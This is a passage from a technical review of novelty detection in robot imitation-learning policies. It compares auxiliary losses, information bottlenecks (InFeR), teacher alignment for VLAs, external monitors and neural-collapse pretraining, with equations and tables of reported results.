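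Willette and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the covariance estimate, which is unreliable with so little data. They measured confidence rather than a density score, so their result is only indirect evidence about novelty detection. But a Mahalanobis score relies on the same kind of estimate, so an engineer with few demonstrations could get poor distances even from a distance-preserving encoder.

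Engineers outside computer vision have also adopted the approach. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) teach SNGP alongside ensembles and Bayesian networks. In their case studies, they predict the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries and the remaining life of aircraft engines. Like robot actions, these are continuous quantities.

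The methods are still well regarded. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give DUQ, DUE and DDU their top rating for detecting novel inputs, level with ensembles but with a fraction of the computation, and rate SNGP slightly lower. As evidence, they mainly cite Mukhoti and colleagues for the first three methods and Liu and colleagues for SNGP. They caution that such rankings change with the dataset and the type of novelty, and refer readers to standardized benchmarks for an independent comparison.

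## The case for keeping or borrowing the information that the task discards

Feature collapse occurs because behaviour cloning does not train the encoder to keep information that never affected the action, and spectral normalization does not change this. Some researchers therefore add an auxiliary objective, an extra training loss that pushes the encoder to keep more information. Others leave the policy unchanged and score novelty in a second network trained on a broader task.

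Neither option needs hard limits on the weights. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* that such limits can make a classifier's confidence less reliable. They add that large pretrained networks usually lack these limits, so distance-aware methods are hard to add afterwards. VLAs start from such networks.

### What each loss preserves

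A reconstruction loss requires a second network, the decoder $D$, which rebuilds the input $x$ from its features $h(x)$. The loss is the squared error $\lVert x - D(h(x))\rVert^2$, summed over all the pixels, so whatever fills much of the image, such as the table and the lighting, affects the loss more than a thin cable does.

Reconstruction is related to the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz inequality. Let $e(x)$ be the length of the reconstruction error, and suppose the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L_D$. For any two inputs, the triangle inequality gives

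$$\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; e(x) + L_D\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert + e(x').$$

Let $x'$ be a training image that the decoder reconstructs with small error $e(x')$. If $x$ is far from $x'$, then either its features are far from those of $x'$ or its reconstruction error $e(x)$ is large, and the loss does not determine which.

Both cases occur in the worked example. Encoder $f$ keeps only $x_1$, and a decoder that outputs $(z, 0)$ rebuilds every demonstration exactly, because $x_2$ was always 0. A reconstruction loss would therefore leave $f$ unchanged. The density score misses the input (0.5, 8), but the decoder returns (0.5, 0), so the reconstruction error is 8. With encoder $g$, the density score flags this input, but the decoder can rebuild it exactly, so the reconstruction error is 0. A monitor that uses only one of these scores can miss an input that the other would catch. The second case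 is a known problem in practice. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, note that reconstruction networks often generalize well enough to rebuild anomalies too.

A contrastive loss needs no decoder. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of the two copies, a common version of the loss is

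$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)},$$

where "sim" is a measure of similarity, $j$ runs over the matching copy and the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The encoder keeps what distinguishes one image from another and drops what the alterations change. An engineer who recolours the copies at random teaches the encoder to ignore colour. A monitor built on that encoder might then miss the green towel that defeated the robot of Xu and colleagues.

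An alignment loss uses a teacher, a network that has already learned from a large and varied set of images and whose weights stay fixed. The policy's features must resemble the teacher's features for the same image, usually after a small conversion network has matched their sizes. The policy then tends to keep what the teacher represents, but it also inherits whatever the teacher ignores. (Sensitivity regularization, another auxiliary objective, penalizes a model that responds too weakly to its input.)

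These losses constrain $f$ only on the training images. If a teacher outputs $(x_1, x_2)$ in the worked example, $f$ can discard $x_2$ and still match the teacher on every demonstration, because $x_2$ is always 0 there and the conversion network can append that constant. To make $f$ keep $x_2$, the engineer needs images in which $x_2$ varies. These images are easier to collect than demonstrations because they need no expert actions, but someone has to anticipate what should vary. Using the teacher as the monitor removes the need to anticipate this, since the teacher outputs 8 for $x_2$ on the novel input.

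### InFeR: a novelty score inside the policy

In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) changed the training of navigation policies so that the policy's own features supply a novelty score. They wanted their robot, which steers from camera images, to detect a failure, find the part of the image responsible and recover, without having seen any examples of failure or recovery.

Their loss is the variational information bottleneck (VIB). An ordinary encoder gives each image $o$ one feature vector. A VIB encoder gives it a normal distribution $q(z\mid o)$, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each feature, and draws the features $z$ from that distribution during training. The ideal objective is to maximize

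$$I(A;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;O),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The features $Z$ should reveal as much as possible about the action $A$ and as little as possible about the observation $O$, with $\beta$ setting the balance. Neither term is practical to compute, so training maximizes an approximation, averaged over the demonstrations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid o)}[\log p(a\mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid o)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big].$$

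The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the image's distribution differs from a fixed reference, the standard normal distribution. For normal distributions with independent features, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right).$$

It is 0 when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. If that held for every image, the features would contain no information about the scene.

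The method adds two linear layers between the vision encoder and the action head to produce the means and variances. The rest of the architecture stays the same, but the policy has to be trained again from scratch, so engineers cannot just add the method to a finished policy.

When the robot runs, the KL divergence of the current image serves as the image's novelty score. If the variances were the same for every image, this score would rank images by the squared length of $\mu$, much as a Mahalanobis distance does. Conformal prediction on held-out demonstrations sets a threshold for each time step. When the score triggers an alarm, Wang and colleagues use Grad-CAM to trace it back through the encoder and produce a heat map of the image regions that raised it. The robot turns away if the map highlights the left or right of the image, and otherwise retraces its recent movements. After several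 unsuccessful attempts, it calls for help.

The training data was 30 hours of driving by human operators along indoor and outdoor paths. Wang and colleagues identified four types of failure outside this data: blacked-out cameras, blocked paths, moving obstacles that suddenly appear at close range, and goal images of places that the robot cannot reach. They divided blocked paths into dead ends, where the robot should ask for help, and local traps, which the robot can escape with a few movements.

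An earlier version of the work, called Fare, includes ten trials per failure type on a four-legged robot. The trials used two policies, one that followed paths and one that moved towards a goal image. In the table, a failure counts as "handled" if the robot detected it and then recovered or called for help, whichever was appropriate.

| Failure | Path policy: detected | Path policy: handled | Goal policy: detected | Goal policy: handled |
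|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out cameras | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dead end | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Local trap | 10 | 8 | – | – |
| Sudden moving obstacle | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Unreachable goal | – | – | 10 | 10 |

The heat map helped with recovery. When the path policy used random corrective movements instead of the heat map, it handled only five of the ten moving obstacles. These trials do not measure false alarms, since each one contained a failure.

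The comparison with other detectors does cover false alarms. The baselines were a normalizing flow, which estimates the probability density of images; random network distillation, which measures how badly one network predicts another's output; an autoencoder, scored by its reconstruction error; and a variational autoencoder, a reconstruction network with a KL penalty like InFeR's. The path policy with InFeR detected failures best by a clear margin, but it sometimes raised an alarm too early at chairs and tables.

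Two results bear on whether a monitor should use the policy's features. The variational autoencoder did much better when Wang and colleagues scored it by the KL divergence of its features than by its reconstruction error, even though the weights were the same. They suggest that compressed features are less noisy than rebuilt images. They also found that methods trained only on images were about as good at detection as methods that learned from actions. Learning from actions did help find the cause. Where InFeR highlighted a closed door, the image-only network highlighted floor textures.

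None of the baselines is a density score on the same policy trained without the bottleneck, so the comparison does not show how much the bottleneck contributes. The failures are also fairly favourable to a monitor inside the policy. The operators steered around obstacles and followed open paths, so behaviour cloning already favoured features that represent both. A harder test would use failures caused by something that never influenced the operators.

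The path policy could still navigate with the bottleneck. It completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park, recovering from three failures without human help. The recovery system was active throughout, so this run does not isolate the bottleneck's effect on driving performance.

### How a compressing loss can reveal novelty

InFeR's loss penalizes information about the image, but only for training images. It pulls their distributions towards the standard normal and does not do this for images that never appear in training, so the penalty need not cause the feature collapse one might expect.

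Suppose that in the worked example a VIB encoder outputs a single feature with mean $0.9x_1 + b x_2$ and variance 0.19. Across the demonstrations, the feature follows the standard normal distribution exactly. The KL score is $0.43 + \mu^2/2$, and 95% of familiar inputs score below 1.98. Because $x_2$ is always 0 in the demonstrations, the loss is the same for every $b$. The novel input (0.5, 8) scores 10.3 and sets off the alarm if $b = 0.5$, but it scores 0.53 and does not if $b = 0$. The loss keeps the scores of familiar inputs low, but whether a novel input scores higher depends on how the encoder happens to respond to it.

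The result changes if $x_2$ varies in the demonstrations without affecting the action. A nonzero $b$ then raises the average penalty by $b^2$ times half the variance of $x_2$ without improving action prediction, so training pushes $b$ towards 0. Plain behaviour cloning would let the encoder keep $x_2$ in a feature that the action head ignores, but the bottleneck penalizes that feature. Suppressing $x_2$ is useful when it is the colour of the table and the demonstrations include several tables, because a new colour is then less likely to cause a false alarm. (Deceptive risk minimization pursues a similar aim more directly, by training features that hide distribution shifts from a detector.) But if something never varied, such as an obstacle that no demonstration contained, the loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder will keep or discard information about it.

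The KL score comes from *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018), in which Alemi, Fischer and Dillon trained a classifier on pictures of clothing and compressed each picture into only three features. Their reference distribution was a mixture of 200 normal distributions, learned along with the classifier, which in effect modelled the density of the training features. The classifier was 92.8% accurate, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary one. The table shows how well three scores separated familiar clothing from other images, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. The "softened" score divides an ordinary classifier's outputs by 100 before converting them to probabilities.

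| Novel images | Ordinary uncertainty | Softened uncertainty | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Clothing upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.897 |
| Clothing mirrored left to right | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.687 |

Three features were enough to detect large changes, so heavy compression does not necessarily hide novelty. The KL score beat the ordinary classifier's uncertainty in every row, though softening, which requires no retraining, did better in two of them. Mirrored clothing was hard for every method to detect, partly because a mirrored T-shirt looks much like the original. Shoes are more informative because they pointed left in the training pictures. Their direction was therefore nearly constant, like $x_2$ in the worked example, and of little use in training. Alemi and colleagues found that mirrored shoes still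 scored markedly higher, so the encoder did respond to the change.

The reference distribution also limits what the score can detect. Apostolopoulou and colleagues show that it acts as a centre of the training data, because the average of the training images' distributions has the smallest average KL divergence from them. InFeR fixes this centre in advance and draws the images towards it. A single centre works poorly for varied data. If the demonstrations form two clusters on opposite sides of the centre, a novel image that lands between them scores lower than the familiar images. Apostolopoulou and colleagues therefore learn several centres and score an image by its expected distance from them. Their method detected novel images better than earlier bottleneck methods and ensembles. A robot that drives through both plazas and parks could well need more than one centre.

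### Aligning a VLA with a teacher

A VLA starts with broad knowledge of images, so its engineers may only need to stop training from erasing it. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) examined how much of this knowledge is lost in OpenVLA, which was built on a vision-language model called PrismaticVLM. The researchers showed both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether each object was present, and extracted the internal vector for the object's name. They then plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The three objects formed separate clusters in PrismaticVLM but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA.

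These plots are suggestive at best, because t-SNE distorts distances, and Kachaev and colleagues call them illustrative only. They also trained a linear classifier to recognize 100 kinds of object from OpenVLA's features. It was 79.9% accurate before they fine-tuned OpenVLA on their own robot task and 77.5% accurate afterwards. This test covers a later stage of training than the plots, but the drop in accuracy is much smaller than the overlapping clusters might suggest.

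In a third test, the robot had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named symbol. OpenVLA succeeded 32% of the time with weather symbols, while PrismaticVLM, which only had to give the board's location, scored 62%. With colours, both scored 69%. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it is useful for control and appears in robot data, while weather symbols do not. This fits the idea that training keeps the information needed for the action. But because the models' tests differed, some of the gap may come from the difficulty of acting rather than from lost knowledge.

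Their remedy is an alignment loss. The image enters the VLA as $k$ patches. For each patch $j$, a conversion network turns the VLA's internal features into a vector $u_j$, and the teacher supplies a vector $z_j$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}(u_j,z_j).$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best. The conversion network has fixed weights, which may be random.

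When Kachaev and colleagues let the conversion network train, the policy generalized less well, probably because the network learned to imitate the teacher while the VLA's own features stayed the same.

They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 demonstrations with a simulated arm, then tested it in 13 settings with changes such as new objects, textures, instructions and starting positions. Alignment raised the success rate in 12 of them, and the average rose from 0.54 to 0.60. Success rose from 0.55 to 0.67 in one setting with altered textures, and from 0.43 to 0.58 with altered positions. It fell from 0.23 to 0.20 in the setting where the object moved partway through the task.

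Freezing the VLA's visual encoder did not work, with success at most 0.05 in every setting. Kachaev and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed features and the parts of the policy that kept changing. Aligning the middle layers of the VLA's main network also worked better than aligning the visual encoder. They conclude that most of the damage happens in the middle and later layers, where the model combines images with language. If so, a monitor may get more information from a VLA's visual encoder than from the features closest to the action.

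These experiments test generalization, not novelty detection. The overlap between cups and knives shows that OpenVLA separates some objects poorly, but not that it maps unfamiliar images onto the features of the robot's demonstrations. Better performance on new textures doesn't imply a better novelty score either, because a policy could succeed by giving new and familiar textures similar features. The linear classifier's higher accuracy after alignment, 82.1%, is more encouraging because it shows that the features kept more of the differences between objects.

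### Scoring novelty in a separate network

Monitoring with a second network requires no compromise with the task, because the policy keeps its weights and features, and its actions change only when the monitor intervenes. The second network adds computation, however, and it contains no information about what the policy can handle.

Rolland and colleagues built a monitor of this kind called FIDeL. It passes camera images through ResNet-18 or DINOv2, two networks pretrained on large image collections, and keeps their weights fixed. From a few dozen demonstrations at most, it records the mean and standard deviation of the features in each image patch at each moment of the task. It then matches the patches of a new image to the recorded ones in the way that minimizes the total mismatch, and uses the total for the best-matching moment as its novelty score.

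The score was tested on ten tasks that people performed by remote control, such as making coffee and sorting screws, and on soldering by a learned policy. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, it reached 0.705 on the ten tasks, compared with 0.652 for a density score from Xu and colleagues and 0.499 for an autoencoder. On soldering, the three scored 0.867, 0.826 and 0.811. A monitor that checks whether the policy's planned actions stay consistent scored 0.536.

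That last comparison is weaker evidence against policy-based monitors than it looks, because the test counted every anomaly, including stray screws on the worktable that did not interfere with the soldering. A policy that rightly ignored the screws would keep its plans consistent, so its monitor would score badly. When Rolland and colleagues relabelled harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that their own detector passed dropped by 23% on the soldering task. They added a vision-language model that compares the image with a demonstration and judges whether the anomaly threatens the task. With this filter, the system caught 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of other images. A broad network supplies the information that the policy discards, but the system then needs a separate component to judge which of that information matters to the task.

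Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to external detectors. Without access to the policy's internal features, such detectors may miss situations in which this particular policy fails, and may raise alarms in situations it could handle. For example, when the goal image shows a place behind a glass door, the robot's camera image may look ordinary. A detector that receives only the camera image cannot identify the goal as unreachable.

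The reverse objection also holds. If a policy fails because its features omit an obstacle, a monitor that reads those features will miss the obstacle too, and only an outside detector could detect it. InFeR's results only partly support the original objection, since detectors that had never been given an action detected failures about as well and were worse mainly at locating the cause.

Records of a policy's successes and failures can connect a broad representation to that policy. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) did this in *Act, Think or Abstain*, using features from the vision-language part of a VLA and without retraining the policy. They reduced the features to 64 dimensions, modelled them with three normal distributions and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. They then trained a small network on runs labelled by outcome to determine whether the robot should act,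 reason further or refuse the task.

With the VLA $\pi_0$, this system scored 0.922 at separating failures from successes on a standard set of simulated tasks and 0.941 on altered versions. The density score of Xu and colleagues reached 0.777 and 0.809. It uses no failed runs, so the labels may explain part of the gap. SAFE, which learns to predict failure from a VLA's internal features, reached 0.822 and 0.894. The detector also adapted to the policy. Under the most severe changes, it stopped a smaller VLA in 236 of 240 runs and $\pi_0$, which succeeded more often, in 195.

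This answers much of the objection about policy-specific failures, but it requires failed runs to learn from. Izzo and colleagues' system also decides only once, before the robot moves, so it cannot react to an obstacle that appears later. Because it reads part of the VLA itself, it can use only the information that part has retained through training.

### When the policy's own features work better

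Some evidence favours the features that behaviour cloning produces. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses them to keep a robot close to its demonstrations. The method measures how far the current features are from the nearest demonstration features. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a dynamics model predicts the features that the planned actions would produce, and the system adjusts the actions to bring the predicted features closer to a demonstration.

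The experiment compared three encoders for detecting and correcting deviations: the policy's own, DINOv2, and a ResNet-18 trained to reconstruct images. The policy itself used its own encoder in every case, so only the space used for detection and correction varied. In the simulated Square task, a robot fits a square nut onto a peg, and in Transport two arms hand over a hammer.

| Features used to detect and correct deviations | Success on Square | Success on Transport |
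|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Policy's own encoder | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Reconstruction encoder | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The reconstruction encoder did worst. On Square, using its feature space to correct the robot was worse than not correcting it, so keeping more of the image can hurt performance if the extra detail is irrelevant. DINOv2 improved on the uncorrected policy in both tasks. On Square, the gap between DINOv2 and the policy's own encoder was 0.04, which is small given that each had a standard deviation of about 0.02. Sun and Song suggest that DINOv2 may respond to features irrelevant to the task.

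The success rates combine detecting deviations with correcting them, so DINOv2's lower rates may not be due to worse detection. DINOv2 outputs 256 patches of 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers per image, and the dynamics model had to learn to predict those features from a few hundred runs. A system could detect deviations well with DINOv2 and still correct them badly.

The deviations in these tasks were also of a kind that a behaviour-cloned policy is likely to represent. The arms drifted or missed a hand-over, and the right action depends directly on where the grippers and objects are. No foreign object appeared that had been irrelevant in every demonstration, as $x_2$ was in the worked example. The results are therefore good evidence for using the policy's own features to catch and correct drift, but weak evidence against using a second network to detect unfamiliar objects. A robot could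 run both monitors, but this would cause more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 5% of familiar runs could together flag up to 10%.

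## The case for letting a policy discard what its task does not need

Sun and Song corrected a robot more successfully with its policy's own features than with those of a broader network. That result fits a third response to feature collapse, which is to accept it because a good policy should discard information its task does not need. A robot that clears plates should move the same way on a white table and a blue one. If its encoder gives both tables the same features, the action head receives an input it already handles well, so no alarm is needed, but an encoder that preserves distances would cause a false alarm.

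### The cost of keeping unused information

Unused information can also disturb the robot's actions. In the worked example, the demonstrations do not determine how strongly the action should depend on $x_2$. Encoder $g$ outputs the features $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2/2$. Suppose its action head outputs $z_1 + v z_2$, where the weight $v$ starts at a random value. Because $z_2$ is 0 in every demonstration, the action loss never changes $v$.

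If $v$ starts at 0.3, the policy still reproduces every demonstration exactly, but on the novel input (0.5, 8) it moves by $0.5 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.7$. If $x_2$ is the colour of the table, the correct move is 0.5, and the policy with encoder $f$ makes that move.

Weight decay reduces the error slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, each update multiplies $v$ by 0.99999. After 100,000 updates, $v$ is still 0.11 and the robot moves by 0.94. A more faithful encoder that kept $x_2$ at full size instead of halving it would increase the error, since the starting weight of 0.3 would then produce a move of 2.9. A stronger response to $x_2$ makes the novel input easier for a monitor to detect, but it also means the input can disturb the action more.

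This is a serious objection to constraining the encoder or adding an auxiliary objective, since both can pass extra information to the action head. It does not apply to a monitor in a separate network, because the policy never receives that network's features. Only the complaint about false alarms still applies to such a monitor.

Some evidence supports that complaint. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) tested two standard novelty scores based on a network's output confidence. Both raised alarms at changes that did not affect the task, and even at environments easier than the training ones. The paper's own detector raises an alarm only when the policy's expected cost rises, and one version guarantees false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 5%. But a detector that relies on the policy's cost in a new environment cannot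 work until the robot has acted there, so it cannot prevent the first accident.

Compression can also improve the policy itself. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) trained a range of policies with an added information bottleneck, the kind of loss Wang and colleagues used to train their navigation robot. It found consistent improvements on two collections of robot tasks, CortexBench and LIBERO.

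### Feature distance as behavioural similarity

If training keeps only the information that matters for control, distances between features should measure how differently the policy needs to behave. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* makes this argument for DEED, a system for training a humanoid robot to restock bags of crisps. DEED fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training features and scores a new state by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest distribution. If the argument is right, the policy will probably mishandle states with large distances.

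There is little evidence for this prediction. After training on 81 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts. One round of further training, which added the robot's own attempts and human corrections, raised this to 21 of 50, but a second round lowered it to 11. The distances indicated that the refined policies had moved towards states rare in the demonstrations, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* attributes the drop to this drift. It does not compare the distances of successful and failed attempts, which would test the claim directly.

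Some of the results count against it. The drift affected the refined policies generally, including the one that improved. The combined training data, which by then included the robot's own attempts, still covered the states that the policies visited, yet the final policy failed 39 times out of 50.

The encoder also receives no images, only 17 numbers for fourteen arm joints, two hand commands and one waist joint. The result therefore cannot show that a camera encoder learns to ignore the right things. The same work recommends keeping lighting and surroundings steady while recording demonstrations, which makes such learning less likely. If the lighting never varies, the action loss provides no evidence about whether it matters. All 81 demonstrations also used one type of crisps.

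### Training features to hide distribution shift

An engineer who knows that some variation is harmless can train the encoder to remove it. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, proposes a loss that does this using the order in which people collected the demonstrations. If the table changed colour halfway through, a detector that processes the features in that order can detect the change. The loss trains the encoder to produce features in which the detector finds no change.

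The detector is a conformal martingale. For each demonstration $i$, it computes $\alpha_i$, the distance from its features to the nearest other features in the sequence so far. It then ranks the newest demonstration, $t$, among all of them:

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t: \alpha_i < \alpha_t\} + \xi_t\,\#\{i \le t: \alpha_i = \alpha_t\}}{t}.$$

The random number $\xi_t$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If all the demonstrations come from the same distribution, the values $p_t$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A change of table colour makes some demonstrations unusually distant from their neighbours, which moves $p_t$ towards 1.

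The martingale is the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the values are not evenly spread. One simple bet multiplies the capital by $2p_t$ after each value $p_t$. For evenly spread values this multiplier averages 1, so the gambler has no expected gain. But five values of 0.99 in a row would turn a capital of 1 into about 30. If a detector raises an alarm when the capital exceeds $1/\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% limit the threshold is 20, so a capital of 30 would raise the alarm.

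Majumdar adds the average capital to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde S_t.$$

Here $T$ is the number of demonstrations, $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, and $\tilde S_t$ is a smoothed version of the capital after demonstration $t$. The smoothing is necessary because ranks change in jumps, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually.

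The robot test used 300 simulated demonstrations of putting a red block into a bowl, in three batches of 100 with slightly different table and bowl colours. The table was mainly blue in all three batches but mainly green in the final test. One network chose where to pick up the block and another where to place it. The picking network still worked with the new colours because the block was still red, so Majumdar applied the penalty only to the placing network. Ordinary behaviour cloning was nearly perfect with the training colours but much worse with the new ones, while the policy with the penalty remained reliable.

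Majumdar also ran the detector on the features of the ordinary policy. The capital rose sharply soon after the first change of colours, as it did on the raw images. Behaviour cloning had therefore kept information about colour, even though the correct placement depended only on the bowl's position. When the policy was trained with the penalty, the detector found no change in its features.

This finding complicates the argument about false alarms. The ordinary policy failed on the green table, so an alarm there would have been correct. A table colour that is irrelevant to the task can still affect a particular policy, and a monitor has to warn of failures in the policy the robot is actually running. But the finding does not show that a density score would have raised the alarm, because the martingale accumulates evidence over many demonstrations, whereas a density score is computed from one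 input at a time.

The penalty can only remove sensitivity to things that varied during training. The colours in the test had no red component, so an encoder could ignore changes in blue and green, satisfy the detector and still fail on a red table. In a subtler example from Majumdar, the bowls are mainly blue and the tables mainly green, with slightly different shades in each half of the data. The encoder could learn to classify anything with green below 0.3 and blue above 0.3 as a bowl. This rule hides the change of shade perfectly, but it mistakes a bright blue table for a bowl.

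The method can also be sensitive to its settings. In a simpler classification test, where the best achievable accuracy was 0.75, accuracy on shifted data ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 depending on $\lambda$.

### Clusters in the features of cloned policies

Behaviour cloning does not remove all irrelevant information, as Majumdar's result shows, but it does organize features around the task. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, looked for neural collapse in policies that act on camera images. They had to define classes, because most robot actions have no natural ones. For tasks that move an object to a target, they based the classes on the target's position and rotation relative to the object. The target can lie to the left or right and ahead or behind, and the object can need a clockwise or anticlockwise turn, which gives eight classes.

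They used three measures of collapse. The first compares the spread within two classes with the distance between their means:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the features in class $c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ is their variance. Of the other two, one measures how much the class means vary in their distance from the overall mean, and the other measures how much the angles between class means vary. All three are 0 under complete collapse.

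The measures fell during training in all three tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft (with its four possible actions as classes), pushing a T-shaped block (500 demonstrations) and stacking blocks (1,000 demonstrations). When Qi and colleagues instead grouped the pushing images by the similarity of the expert's actions, the first measure rose. The encoder had apparently grouped images by what the robot still had to achieve. The clustering cannot be complete, because eight points cannot represent how far to push, which the robot also needs to know.

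With only 100 demonstrations of pushing, the clusters were looser and the policy performed worse. Qi and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to minimize the three measures for 50 epochs (passes through the data), then trained the whole policy by behaviour cloning for another 50. The baseline used behaviour cloning for all 100 epochs. One version of the pretraining defined the classes by the target's relative position, and the other by how the expert's next actions moved the object. The scores below give the fraction of the target area that the object covered.

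| Shape pushed | Behaviour cloning only | Pretrained on target classes | Pretrained on action classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.202 | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| O | 0.423 | 0.720 | 0.769 |
| B | 0.385 | 0.504 | 0.488 |
| T | 0.241 | 0.347 | 0.351 |

The 10% to 35% gains that Qi and colleagues report for a ResNet encoder are in percentage points. Relative to the baseline, the scores rose by 27% to 87%. With DINOv2, the gains were only 0 to 9 points. On a real robot arm, pretraining raised the number of successes out of 10 from 5 to 8 with 100 demonstrations, and from 6 to 9 with 200 demonstrations and a cluttered background.

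The gains are evidence for organizing features around the task, but they do not show how much discarding information helps. Pretraining used labels for the object's exact position and rotation, which the baseline never received, and these labels may explain part of the improvement.

Another experiment by the same team more clearly supports the idea that control needs specialized features. A ResNet pretrained to classify photographs scored about 30% on pushing when its weights stayed fixed, no better than fixed random weights. Training it on the task raised its score to 63%.

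### How far compression goes

A form of neural collapse also occurs with continuous actions, where there are no classes. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* that the features of training examples settle into a space with about as many dimensions as the output. In one dataset of 600,000 simulated driving images, where the outputs were speed and steering angle, the image features came to lie close to a plane. This happened with even slight weight decay, but not without it. Rangamani and Unal (2026) found the same structure in layers below the last one in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*.

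Suppose the action is $Wz + b$, and the features $z$ vary only in the directions that affect $Wz$. Then the action determines the features, so a density score on them can flag only unusual actions. In the worked example, the robot that is about to hit the obstacle plans to move by 0.5, which is an ordinary action, so the score stays low. The monitor would miss the collision because feature distance would measure behavioural similarity, as DEED's argument requires.

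Andriopoulos and colleagues measured this structure on familiar data, and a novel image might have features outside the plane. A density score would easily detect such an image, because the training features hardly vary in that direction.

Compression can also discard information that the task needs. In a second study, *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on five simulated locomotion tasks. The most strongly collapsed networks had the highest errors on new test data, and their features typically occupied fewer dimensions than the actions did. For a hopping robot with three joint torques, some collapsed features lay along a single curve, which cannot represent three torques that vary independently. Networks whose features occupied more dimensions than the actions did sometimes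 improved with more compression, particularly when data was scarce or noisy. The advice to discard what the task does not need is therefore sound, but a training method can easily discard too much.

### ORION: when the choice of structure matters

The pretraining method of Qi and colleagues pushes all classes equally far apart, which suits some tasks better than others. When a robot steers towards a goal, its directions run in order from far left to far right, and neighbouring directions need similar actions. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (Son, Kim and Seo, 2026) introduces ORION, a pretraining method that preserves this order.

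ORION divides the view ahead into five directions and adds a class for goals outside the view. One loss separates the classes, using the same ratio of spread to distance as Qi and colleagues. Another places the means of the five directions in order along a line. A third suppresses variation away from that line:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert (I - ww^\top)(h_n - \mu_{y_n})\right\rVert^2.$$

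Here $w$ is a unit vector along the line, $h_n$ holds the features of image $n$, and $\mu_{y_n}$ is the mean of its class. After pretraining, the whole policy trains by behaviour cloning without these losses, so the encoder can recover information needed for the actions.

Son and colleagues compared ORION with NoMaD, which is the same navigation policy without pretraining, and with a version of Qi and colleagues' method. Each policy made 100 attempts at each of four simulated routes.

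| Route | NoMaD | Equal-spacing pretraining | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, basic | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Indoor, intersection | 17% | 12% | 91% |
| Outdoor, basic | 88% | 89% | 94% |
| Outdoor, several intersections | 48% | 40% | 74% |

Pretraining with equal spacing lowered the success rate on three of the four routes, while ORION raised it on all four. Son and colleagues claim a gain of up to 26 percentage points, which matches the outdoor route with several intersections, but their results show a gain of 74 points at the indoor intersection. They also claim a reduction of up to 71% in jerky steering, but the figures for the basic outdoor route show a 79% reduction. They don't explain why their headline claims omit the larger gains.

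The real-world gains were smaller. ORION succeeded in 6 of 10 indoor runs, 7 of 10 campus runs and 2 of 6 field runs, while NoMaD succeeded in 4, 6 and 1.

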